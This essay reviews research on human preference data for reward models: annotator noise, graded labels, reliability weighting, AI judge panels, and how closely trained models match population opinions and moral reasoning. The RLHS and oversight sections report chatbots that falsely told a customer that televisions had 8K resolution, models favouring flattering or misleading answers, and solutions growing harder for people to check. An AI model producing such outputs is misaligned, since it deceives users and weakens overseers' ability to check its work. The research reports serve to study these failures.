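Later work complicates the case for light filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 16 million comparisons that people and language models curated together, with fewer than 20 trained annotators. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.8% of the collection, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. This is good evidence that careful curation can make up for having much less data, but the two reward models differed in more than their data, so the result doesn't show that filtering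 itself beats crowds.

The choice of training method also affects how much label errors reduce a reward model's accuracy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports tests on 40,000 comparisons with simulated errors in 5% to 38% of the labels. Bradley–Terry models did better than ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but lost more accuracy as errors increased. Human annotation is probably closer to the noisy end of that range, judging by the agreement rates reported earlier.

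### Graded labels

A developer can also reduce noise by letting annotators give more than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. A binary label from a random person is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. Now suppose annotators can also declare a tie, recorded as 0.5. If 60% of people choose A and the other 40% declare a tie, the average label is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that, under such conditions, finer labels lead to the same reward model as binary labels when data is unlimited, but help the model learn from less data.

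They tested this by training two small reward models on labels of different precision and measuring their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact percentages | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On comparisons similar to the training data, the kind of label made less than one percentage point of difference.

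In this experiment, a larger reward model, rather than a crowd, supplied the exact percentages, and Liu and colleagues randomly generated the coarser labels from them. Their central assumption, which they call "wisdom of the crowd", is that annotators' labels average out to the true share of the population that prefers each response. They cite Galton's study of a crowd guessing an ox's weight in support, but that weight didn't depend on anyone's guess. Even if the assumption holds, it makes the reward model accurate only about what the population prefers, which may not be the correct response.

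It is also unclear what percentage a graded label should represent. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, but their five-level experiment used 80%, and the plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example. The proposed instruction would also require annotators to predict other people's opinions as well as consult their own. The surprisingly popular method avoids mixing the two by recording people's predictions separately from their own answers.

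### Weighting annotators by reliability

Letting an expert outvote two less reliable people, as in the earlier example, requires knowing who the expert is, and a developer often has no correct answers to test annotators on. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. The expert was right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. If their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent, the expert agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. Those three rates are enough to recover each person's accuracy if we assume that annotators are generally better than chance.

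In practice, a computer alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing much. It estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to annotators with higher estimated reliability, then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they gave those answers. Each annotator's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right, which here is 2.2 for the expert and 0.4 for each of the others.

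In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied a related method to preference training. The method calculates the weights in one step from the correlations between annotators' choices. The researchers simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people comparing the movements of a virtual robot, with most error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. Weighting helped most when some people were much more reliable than others. Robots trained on the weighted labels also performed better.

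The method has two limits for language models. It requires every annotator to judge every pair, whereas most RLHF comparisons have had one annotator each. It also identifies unreliable people by their disagreement with the rest, so it can treat an unusual preference as an error. In another simulation, 11 people wanted the robot to run and four wanted it to jump. The weights separated the two groups clearly, and Chhan and colleagues see this as a way to discover minority views. But if a developer used the same weights to produce one set of labels, the four would count for less because they wanted something different. Discounting them makes sense if the labels are evidence about a fact, but not if they are meant to represent the group.

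### One label each, or several

A developer collecting 1,000 labels could get one for each of 1,000 pairs of responses or five for each of 200. If annotators are right 70% of the time and err independently, taking the majority of five labels raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. The more accurate dataset isn't necessarily better for training, because a reward model pools labels across similar pairs anyway and the extra pairs cover more kinds of response.

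Recent tests tend to favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item, but they come from related problems. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared the two approaches for predicting a whole panel's answers, using recordings and dialogues that people had labelled for emotion. Labelling more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions by less than half as much as the first extra label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that favours labelling more items if the budget is large enough, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

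The answer changes when developers evaluate a model instead of training it. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), two measures of error needed 40 to 100 ratings per item to reach statistical significance with a total of 1,000 ratings, depending on the resampling method. Researchers need many people to judge an item if they want to know how opinion on it divides.

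None of this settles the matter for reward models trained on human preferences, where one label per comparison still seems to be the norm. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four annotations per comparison but kept one at random to imitate typical RLHF data.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers who replace human annotators with language models sometimes have several models vote, hoping that the models' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In three tests, the models read short texts and decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. A fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench.

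| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Prediction if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The last column applies the effective-number formula from the previous section to the judges' errors. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

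Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dawid and Skene's method of pooling judgements did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI, and no stable pooling method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

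Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would supply four to six effective votes on the same items, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because the simulated human panels drew each label independently from the recorded answers, and the correct answer was the majority of those same answers. A mistake that most of the 100 people made would therefore have counted as correct. The estimate still suggests that a panel of models is a poor substitute for a sample of people if the aim is to reproduce what people would say.

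Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) had more success with reliability weights in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. They pooled nine small models, each with up to three billion parameters, on 1,560 questions with known answers.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, using how often each model gave each answer | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Reliability weights, using one answer per model | 72.3% |
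| Reliability weights, using how often each model gave each answer | 76.9% |

A version of Dawid and Skene's method estimated the weights without using any correct answers, and these did about as well as weights based on correct answers. Kohli's result was probably different because the judges in that panel had similar error rates on MNLI, between 28% and 36%, which left little to gain from weighting some more than others. The small models varied much more in ability. One was weak overall but the best at mathematics, and most of the pool's advantage over its best member came from mathematical questions.

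Even in this pool, the models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent judges would. The method assumes that their errors are independent and counts every agreement as evidence of reliability, so its confidence was far too high, averaging 99% when only 77% of its verdicts were right.

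## How closely trained models match the populations they are compared with

Researchers can compare a model with a population without knowing how the model was trained. They give it questions that a large sample of people has already answered and measure how close its answers are to theirs. The result depends heavily on which aspect of the group's judgement they compare. A model may predict a group's average answer very well but still give a much narrower range of answers than the group does, or reach the group's verdicts for different reasons.

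### Predicting the average

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as reading, kissing and laughing, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants, all Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

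GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89) and were off by 0.68 points on average. Every participant's own ratings were further from the averages. Three models released later in 2025 were closer to the averages than at least 96% of participants.

The model had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own views. Strimling and colleagues defend comparing the two by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of a shared norm, so someone far from the average has misjudged the norm. This is plausible for fighting in church, but less so for bringing a dog on a bus, where people may simply disagree. The researchers suggest asking people to predict the average too in a future test.

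A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by always choosing the more popular answer. Suppose 70% of people always prefer response A and 30% always prefer response B. A model that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). As in the painkiller example, a model that reproduced the split would do worse, also agreeing with a random person 58% of the time. Tests that reward agreement with individuals therefore favour models that leave out the minority's view.

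The same thing happens with ratings on a scale. If people's ratings have variance σ², the squared distance between two people's ratings averages 2σ², but the squared distance between a person's rating and the group average averages only σ². A perfect predictor of the group average has no error, while anyone whose rating differs from that average has some. The spread of ratings in the appropriateness data implies that a typical participant was roughly 1.6 points from the average. GPT-4.5 clearly encoded a lot of information about American norms, but its lead over individuals is a poor measure of how much.

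The models also shared some mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, perhaps because they pictured hymns and prayers, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and two of the three later models were also too low. All four underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the movies. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging their estimates would remove only part of the error, as Kohli found with panels of AI judges.

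### Matching the spread of opinion

An average doesn't show how opinion divides. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced a test that compares the full spread of answers, which many researchers have since adapted. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer. A score of 1 means the model's probabilities match the public's shares exactly, and the lowest possible score is 0. The score falls further when a model puts probability on "not at all" that belongs on "a great deal" than when the two answers are neighbours.

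All 60 demographic groups they examined were closer to the general population than any of the models was. The models trained on human feedback usually did worse than the base models. The table compares two of OpenAI's models with three political groups:

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
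| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The model trained on feedback was closest to liberals, but the base model matched even liberals better. The feedback-trained model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, often the most common one among liberals and moderates. For example, its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, whereas Democrats were more divided. Its answers were close to the majority verdict of some groups but did not closely match any group's opinion distribution.

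OpenAI's feedback-trained models were generally closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Santurkar and colleagues note that this resembles OpenAI's description of the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young and often had degrees. They don't conclude that the annotators caused the lean, because the data behind OpenAI's commercial models was not public.

The base models' higher scores are also weaker evidence of a match than they seem, because a model can score fairly well by spreading its answers evenly. On the economic questions in a later test, giving all four answers equal shares would score about 0.81 by this measure, and the base models scored between 0.77 and 0.83 for the political and income groups. In *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in how closely its opinions matched those stated by OLMo, an open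 model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, and so were the model's.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran the later test. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, they argue that conflicting results in this field come partly from mixing up two tasks. In emulation, a model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model directly states the share for each answer, for example 40% for the first and 20% for each of the others.

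Three base models and their post-trained versions were tested on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models simulated Americans in general and six particular groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, they replied in their own words, as if to an interviewer, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's four answers. This prevented a model from favouring an option because of its place in the list. Each error below is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one.

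| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-trained models were much worse than their base models at emulation in all three pairs and better at estimation in two. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 14.2%. Assuming equal shares for every answer, which requires no knowledge of the public, gives an error of 27.1%, and the post-trained models' emulation was less accurate than that. The base models did about as well as equal shares on this measure. On a second measure, which penalizes near misses less, they beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons.

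The post-trained models did badly at emulation because they kept giving similar replies. Their replies were 8 to 14 times more alike than the base models' replies, measured by the word pairs they contained, even though the researchers had raised the sampling temperature to increase variety. One possible explanation is that a post-trained model always answers as a helpful assistant, and so produces an assistant's imitation of a Republican. A simpler one is that training concentrates probability on fewer responses, whatever the character. Grief-Albert and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. They also don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, because companies don't release the base versions of those models.

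The view a model attributes to a group can differ from the one it acts on when choosing an answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three models to predict the opinions of people in particular countries, using questions from the World Values Survey. They compared the percentages each model wrote out with the probabilities it gave to the answers when it had to choose one. The two methods produced different top answers on 37% of the questions. The written percentages matched real opinion better overall, mainly because they were more spread out, but the top answers from the two methods were about equally accurate.

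In both cases, the prompt told the model to speak for a group, so neither distribution shows how the model would answer a user who asked for advice without that instruction.

### Which groups differ from which

A model can also match a population's overall distribution of answers but misrepresent how groups within it differ. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. The base models also showed more accurately which groups resembled each other. The post-trained models gave too little variety within each group and too much contrast between groups, which is close to stereotyping.

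da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured such differences in much finer detail. They divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 cells by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models then answered questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust as a member of each cell. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, and several open ones.

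One measure, accuracy, is how close a model's answers are to each group's survey answers. Another, structure, is whether the same pairs of groups are similar or different in the model's answers as in the survey. Suppose the shares of people who trust others are 30% in group X, 35% in group Y and 70% in group Z. A model that answers 35% for X, 70% for Y and 30% for Z has the right average and the right amount of variation, but it makes Y the unusual group instead of Z.

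Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, while the median structure score was 0.06, barely above no relationship. Giving every cell the survey's overall distribution was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations, so even the models' accuracy reflected little knowledge of the groups. Most models made the cells too similar, but making them more different seldom helped. Of the nine combinations in which an unmodified model exaggerated the variation between cells, only one had a structure score above 0.1.

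These results look much worse than those for the base models in *Emulate or Estimate?*, whose equivalent correlations were between 0.61 and 0.75, but the tasks probably differed greatly in difficulty. The disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about the economy is well known, whereas few texts discuss how happiness differs between married and divorced pensioners in Mexico. With so many cells, some of the differences in the survey are probably due to chance, which no model could predict. Even so, a developer who checked only the overall match would not notice that a model got the differences between groups wrong.

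Most of this research concerns Americans. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using a version of the score from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop. *Mind the Gap* concludes that models consistently fail to represent religious views. Its more detailed results are less clear, since GPT-4o-mini scored even lower, 88.8%, on questions about demographic matters such as age and income.

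Asking in a local language helped in some ways, but a model can evidently write a language fluently without reflecting its speakers' opinions. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced one measure of error from 0.47 to 0.32, but another only from 0.49 to 0.47. For a small Llama model in Taiwan, the first measure stayed above 0.8 in both languages, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference.

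### The opinions that reward models favour

Reward models are trained directly on annotators' choices, so they might show more clearly than finished assistants whose preferences training passes on. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions and on PRISM's conversations. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares with the Bradley–Terry model's exponential formula.

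How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, with scores from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.67 across all groups in the Pew data, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt barely changed a model's match with that group and often made it slightly worse.

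This is nearly the opposite of the lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-trained models, and closer to what they found in base models. One possible reason is that when a reward model's scores are close together, the formula gives all answers similar shares, so the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided match best. That would produce a consistent ranking of groups even if annotators' preferences had no effect on it. Elle doesn't test this explanation.

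Elle also argues that only the ranking of responses matters, because reward models with the same ranking produce the same assistant. But training penalizes moving away from the starting model, so the size of the score gaps matters as well as their order. The tests date mostly from 2024 and cover older models, so their results may not apply to the reward models developers use now.

### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

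Moral questions allow a further comparison because people can give reasons for their verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They compared about 52,000 human verdicts with those of ten models. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

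The best single models differed from the forum by 25 percentage points on average in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. A mixed panel of models did slightly better, at 22 points. The models matched the forum closely when nearly everyone on it agreed and least well when opinion was evenly divided, with the best single models off by about 34 points.

A model that always gave the majority's verdict would show the same pattern. It would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agreed and by 45 points when 55% did. The real models did somewhat better on the most divisive dilemmas, so they varied their verdicts a little. But the growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that they understood the hard cases less well.

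The models' reasons were also less varied. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists. Giving the models sets of values drawn from people's explanations improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%. The forum's users are not a representative sample of any population, and a language model identified the values, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

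A model can also agree with people's verdicts while giving different reasons for them. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the majority's verdict 88–89% of the time. In one scenario, someone says they needn't pay a toll because they stole the car. All three people and all three models rejected the excuse. Two of the people said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classified the excuse as morally wrong.

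This pattern was common in scenarios about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. In a new case, someone who thinks the theft is irrelevant would also reject a harmless excuse that has nothing to do with tolls, but a model that tests for wrongdoing might accept it.

The human annotators didn't agree much about reasons. When they chose moral principles to explain why an ordinary action was wrong, the overlap between two people's choices was 0.42, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between a person and a model was only slightly lower, at 0.35, and that figure includes several weaker models. The leading models agreed with each other much more than the annotators did, with an overlap of 0.69. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might have disagreed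 more.

A model's moral priorities may be stable only when its choices are averaged. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations, such as causing physical harm and betraying a group, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of examples and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment had also ranked physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad.

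Only 36 of the 60 individual sets fitted any single ranking, and none of those rankings matched the averaged ones. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging can hide this effect. For example, if a model calls harm worse than disloyalty 90% of the time when harm comes first but 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild but steady preference.

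The test is strict because it ranks seven kinds of violation and counts a swap of two adjacent ones as a different ranking. It also recorded each model's first word without letting the model reason, and models that reason first may answer more consistently. But the result is a reason for caution about many of the comparisons in this section, which average over questions, prompts or repeated answers before comparing models with people.

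### What preference training contributes

None of these comparisons alone shows that pooled human preferences caused a model's behaviour. OpenAI had not fully described how it built the two models in the table above, so they may differ in more than their feedback training. The matched pairs in *Emulate or Estimate?* are better evidence, but "post-trained" covers several stages, and human preferences may have been used in only one. To separate the causes, researchers have to test a model between stages, or change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

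In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took the first approach. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the models' answers came early, while they were learning to imitate example answers. A small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration after training on conversations with an older OpenAI model, and almost all of that increase came in the first tenth of training. Training on a different set of examples made the model more supportive without changing how likely it was to answer neutrally.

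Preference training then changed much less. The chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same stance, so comparing them does little to shift a model's stance. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers clearly differed in stance, preference training did shift the models. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from standard data minimal, which seems too strong, since one method made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive. Still, their results suggest that annotators who choose the clearer or more helpful answer may have little effect on a model's politics.

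Pre-training also affects which values a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma models, with the source and amount of preference data held constant. The reward models still favoured different values, and the paper traces the differences to the probabilities in the base models. The same annotators' choices can therefore produce reward models with different leanings.

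Training stages other than preference training also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models through the same three stages. In the line that reasons before answering, most of the loss came from training on example answers, which left the model with only 36% of the base model's variety on a set of school mathematics problems. In the other line, the largest loss came with DPO. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model typically kept 94%. These figures cover variety in solutions, summaries and other texts, so variety in opinions may change differently.

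In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of how a group's share of the data affects a model. They selected survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures, raising the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

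On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the majority's share. This happened with every training method, including imitation alone, so it isn't specific to preference training. The exaggeration was weakest when the last stage was a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers, and letting the models reason before answering removed most of it. On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but less strongly.

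Liu, Xu and colleagues also tried to correct a model's lean towards one group by training it further. Training it to imitate a roughly even mixture of the two groups' answers brought it back to the middle, however far it had leaned. DPO on an even mixture left it close to where it had started, and correcting a strong lean with DPO required data in which the other group had a clear majority. A model trained on a preference dataset that represents two groups equally can therefore still favour one of them.

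## How far the competence of the judges limits the model

A model trained on people's judgements can write better work than those people can, and their competence only partly limits what it learns to favour. Relying on human judges brings four separate limits, which have different remedies. Annotators disagree, which caps the accuracy that a researcher can measure. They also share some mistakes, which training passes on to the model. Some work is too difficult for them to check. And if a developer hires experts instead, the experts may disagree about what good work is.

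### Judging is often easier than producing

Evaluating a model's work is easier than producing it, just as a student who can't find a proof may still be able to follow one. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) treats this as the basis for supervising AI on hard tasks.

Suppose annotators can write a correct answer to only 30% of a set of questions, but can pick the correct answer out of a pair 80% of the time. The starting model answers correctly in 20% of its attempts. If the annotators' mistakes are random, the best-fitting score gap between right and wrong answers is about 1.4 on every question. With β at 0.25, training raises the model's share of correct answers from 20% to 98%. The model is then right more often than its annotators are, both when they write answers (30%) and when they choose between two (80%).

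The annotators might instead be right 80% of the time because they always recognise the correct answer on 80% of questions and always prefer a wrong one on the rest. Training would then make the model almost always right on the questions they can judge and almost always wrong on the others, so its accuracy would level off at about 80%. A developer who knew only that the annotators were 80% accurate couldn't tell which result to expect.

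Even good judges can choose only from the answers they are shown. Training rescales the probabilities the starting model gives to possible answers, so if that model almost never writes a correct answer, annotators who would recognise one get almost no chance to reward it.

### Disagreement and measured accuracy

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of annotators' choices that it predicts. If 80% of people prefer the better response in every pair, a reward model can score at most 80%, even if it ranks every pair correctly, because one label in five favours the worse response.

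Some of those labels are plain mistakes. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared annotators' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight models agreed with the annotator on 37% of comparisons, and all eight disagreed with the annotator on 7%. In one comparison where all eight disagreed, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator rejected a reply that suggested a bed and toys and chose one that suggested asking the dog.

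Three new annotators then judged 160 of the comparisons, and could call both responses good or both bad. Yeh and colleagues examined cases where the new majority and all eight reward models contradicted the original label, and attributed 64% to mislabelling. They also trained a model on an automatically cleaned version of the data. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data in up to 77% of cases.

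That figure counts ties as successes. The eight reward models were also trained on preference data, so they may share some of the annotators' tastes. Using their verdicts to clean the data could therefore remove unusual opinions as well as mistakes.

### When annotators make the same mistake

Suppose one answer to a question is confident and wrong, another is hesitant and right, and 60% of people prefer the confident one. A label from one random person has a 60% chance of favouring the wrong answer, while the majority of 101 labels has a 98% chance, because Condorcet's theorem implies that larger majorities are more likely to be wrong when each person is right less than half the time. As labels accumulate, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers settles at about 0.41 in favour of the wrong one.

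Optimisation then magnifies the gap. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, training with β at 1 makes the wrong answer 60% likely, and training with β at 0.1 makes it 98% likely, even though 40% of annotators avoided that mistake. The same arithmetic applies to length, flattery or any other trait that most annotators like but that has little to do with being right. Anthropic's early reward model may have learned to give high scores to polished but misleading responses this way.

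Collecting more labels from similar people can't correct the mistake, but giving the judges more information might. If half of the people who preferred the confident answer looked up the fact and changed their minds, its support would fall from 60% to 30%, and the same training would favour the right answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of giving judges more information. They trained chatbots built on Llama models to advise people about shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping test, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them before buying one or none. The customer's utility was −1 if they bought a product that lacked a feature they required and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. A customer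 who paid $1,000 when an $800 product was also suitable scored 0.8.

A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two conversations with a chatbot was better. When it chose before learning how the purchase had turned out, training on its choices steadily raised satisfaction, but average utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although none did. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before choosing, satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. The chatbots trained on choices made before the outcome was known also did worse on general tests of truthfulness and related qualities than they had before training.

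One language model supplied all the ratings, so they shared the same blind spots. The experiment shows that training can exploit a judge's misplaced optimism, but not how often human annotators would make this mistake. Liang and colleagues did test the finished chatbots on people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when using the versions trained on outcomes.

### Work that annotators can't check

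Some work may be too complicated for people to judge even after they have used it, whereas a customer eventually finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether that code was safe to run.

If annotators can't assess safety, they will either split evenly, which gives the reward model no signal, or judge by something they can see. Suppose 52% of them choose the tidier of two programs. If β is 0.02 and the model was equally likely to produce either program before training, the trained model would produce the tidier one 98% of the time, whether or not it was safe.

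AI can help people check such work, though the early results were modest. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment that trained a model to criticise code, using programs in which people had planted bugs. The model got better at finding planted bugs. The team then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Those who saw the model's criticism were more accurate on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

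Training can also make work harder to check. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. As training went on, people with 45 seconds to judge each solution became less accurate. The team then trained one solver to convince a small checking model of correct solutions and another to convince it of wrong ones. With this method, people's accuracy rose during training and they needed less time. But the solver performed well below what Leike thought the model could do.

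### Paying for better judges

Developers can also hire specialists. Suppose a specialist picks the right answer 90% of the time and a crowd worker 60% of the time. If the workers' errors are independent, a majority vote of about 40 workers matches the specialist. If each worker charges a dollar per label, the crowd is cheaper when the specialist charges more than about $40 per label.

The comparison changes if the workers share a misconception about a fifth of the questions. Their majority can then be right at most about 80% of the time, however many labels the developer buys, while the specialist still reaches 90%. Expertise is therefore worth most when a crowd's mistakes are shared, since a developer can reduce random errors by buying more labels.

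The benefit in real preference training is hard to quantify. The Skywork result described earlier supports careful curation, but language models helped to select the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Leike adds that this remedy eventually stops working, because at some level of difficulty there will be nobody left to hire who can give better labels.

### When experts disagree

Experts may also lack a common standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

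| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would match about 50% of the time. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which combines discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement between the pairs. This fits the auditorium experiment by Navajas and colleagues, where talking made answers more alike within groups but more different between them. Confidence became a better guide to agreement after discussion, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

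To build a test for models, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of these pairs. Because these were clear cases, agreement would be lower for an ordinary selection of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions but did much worse when they addressed the same one, apparently because it gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question.

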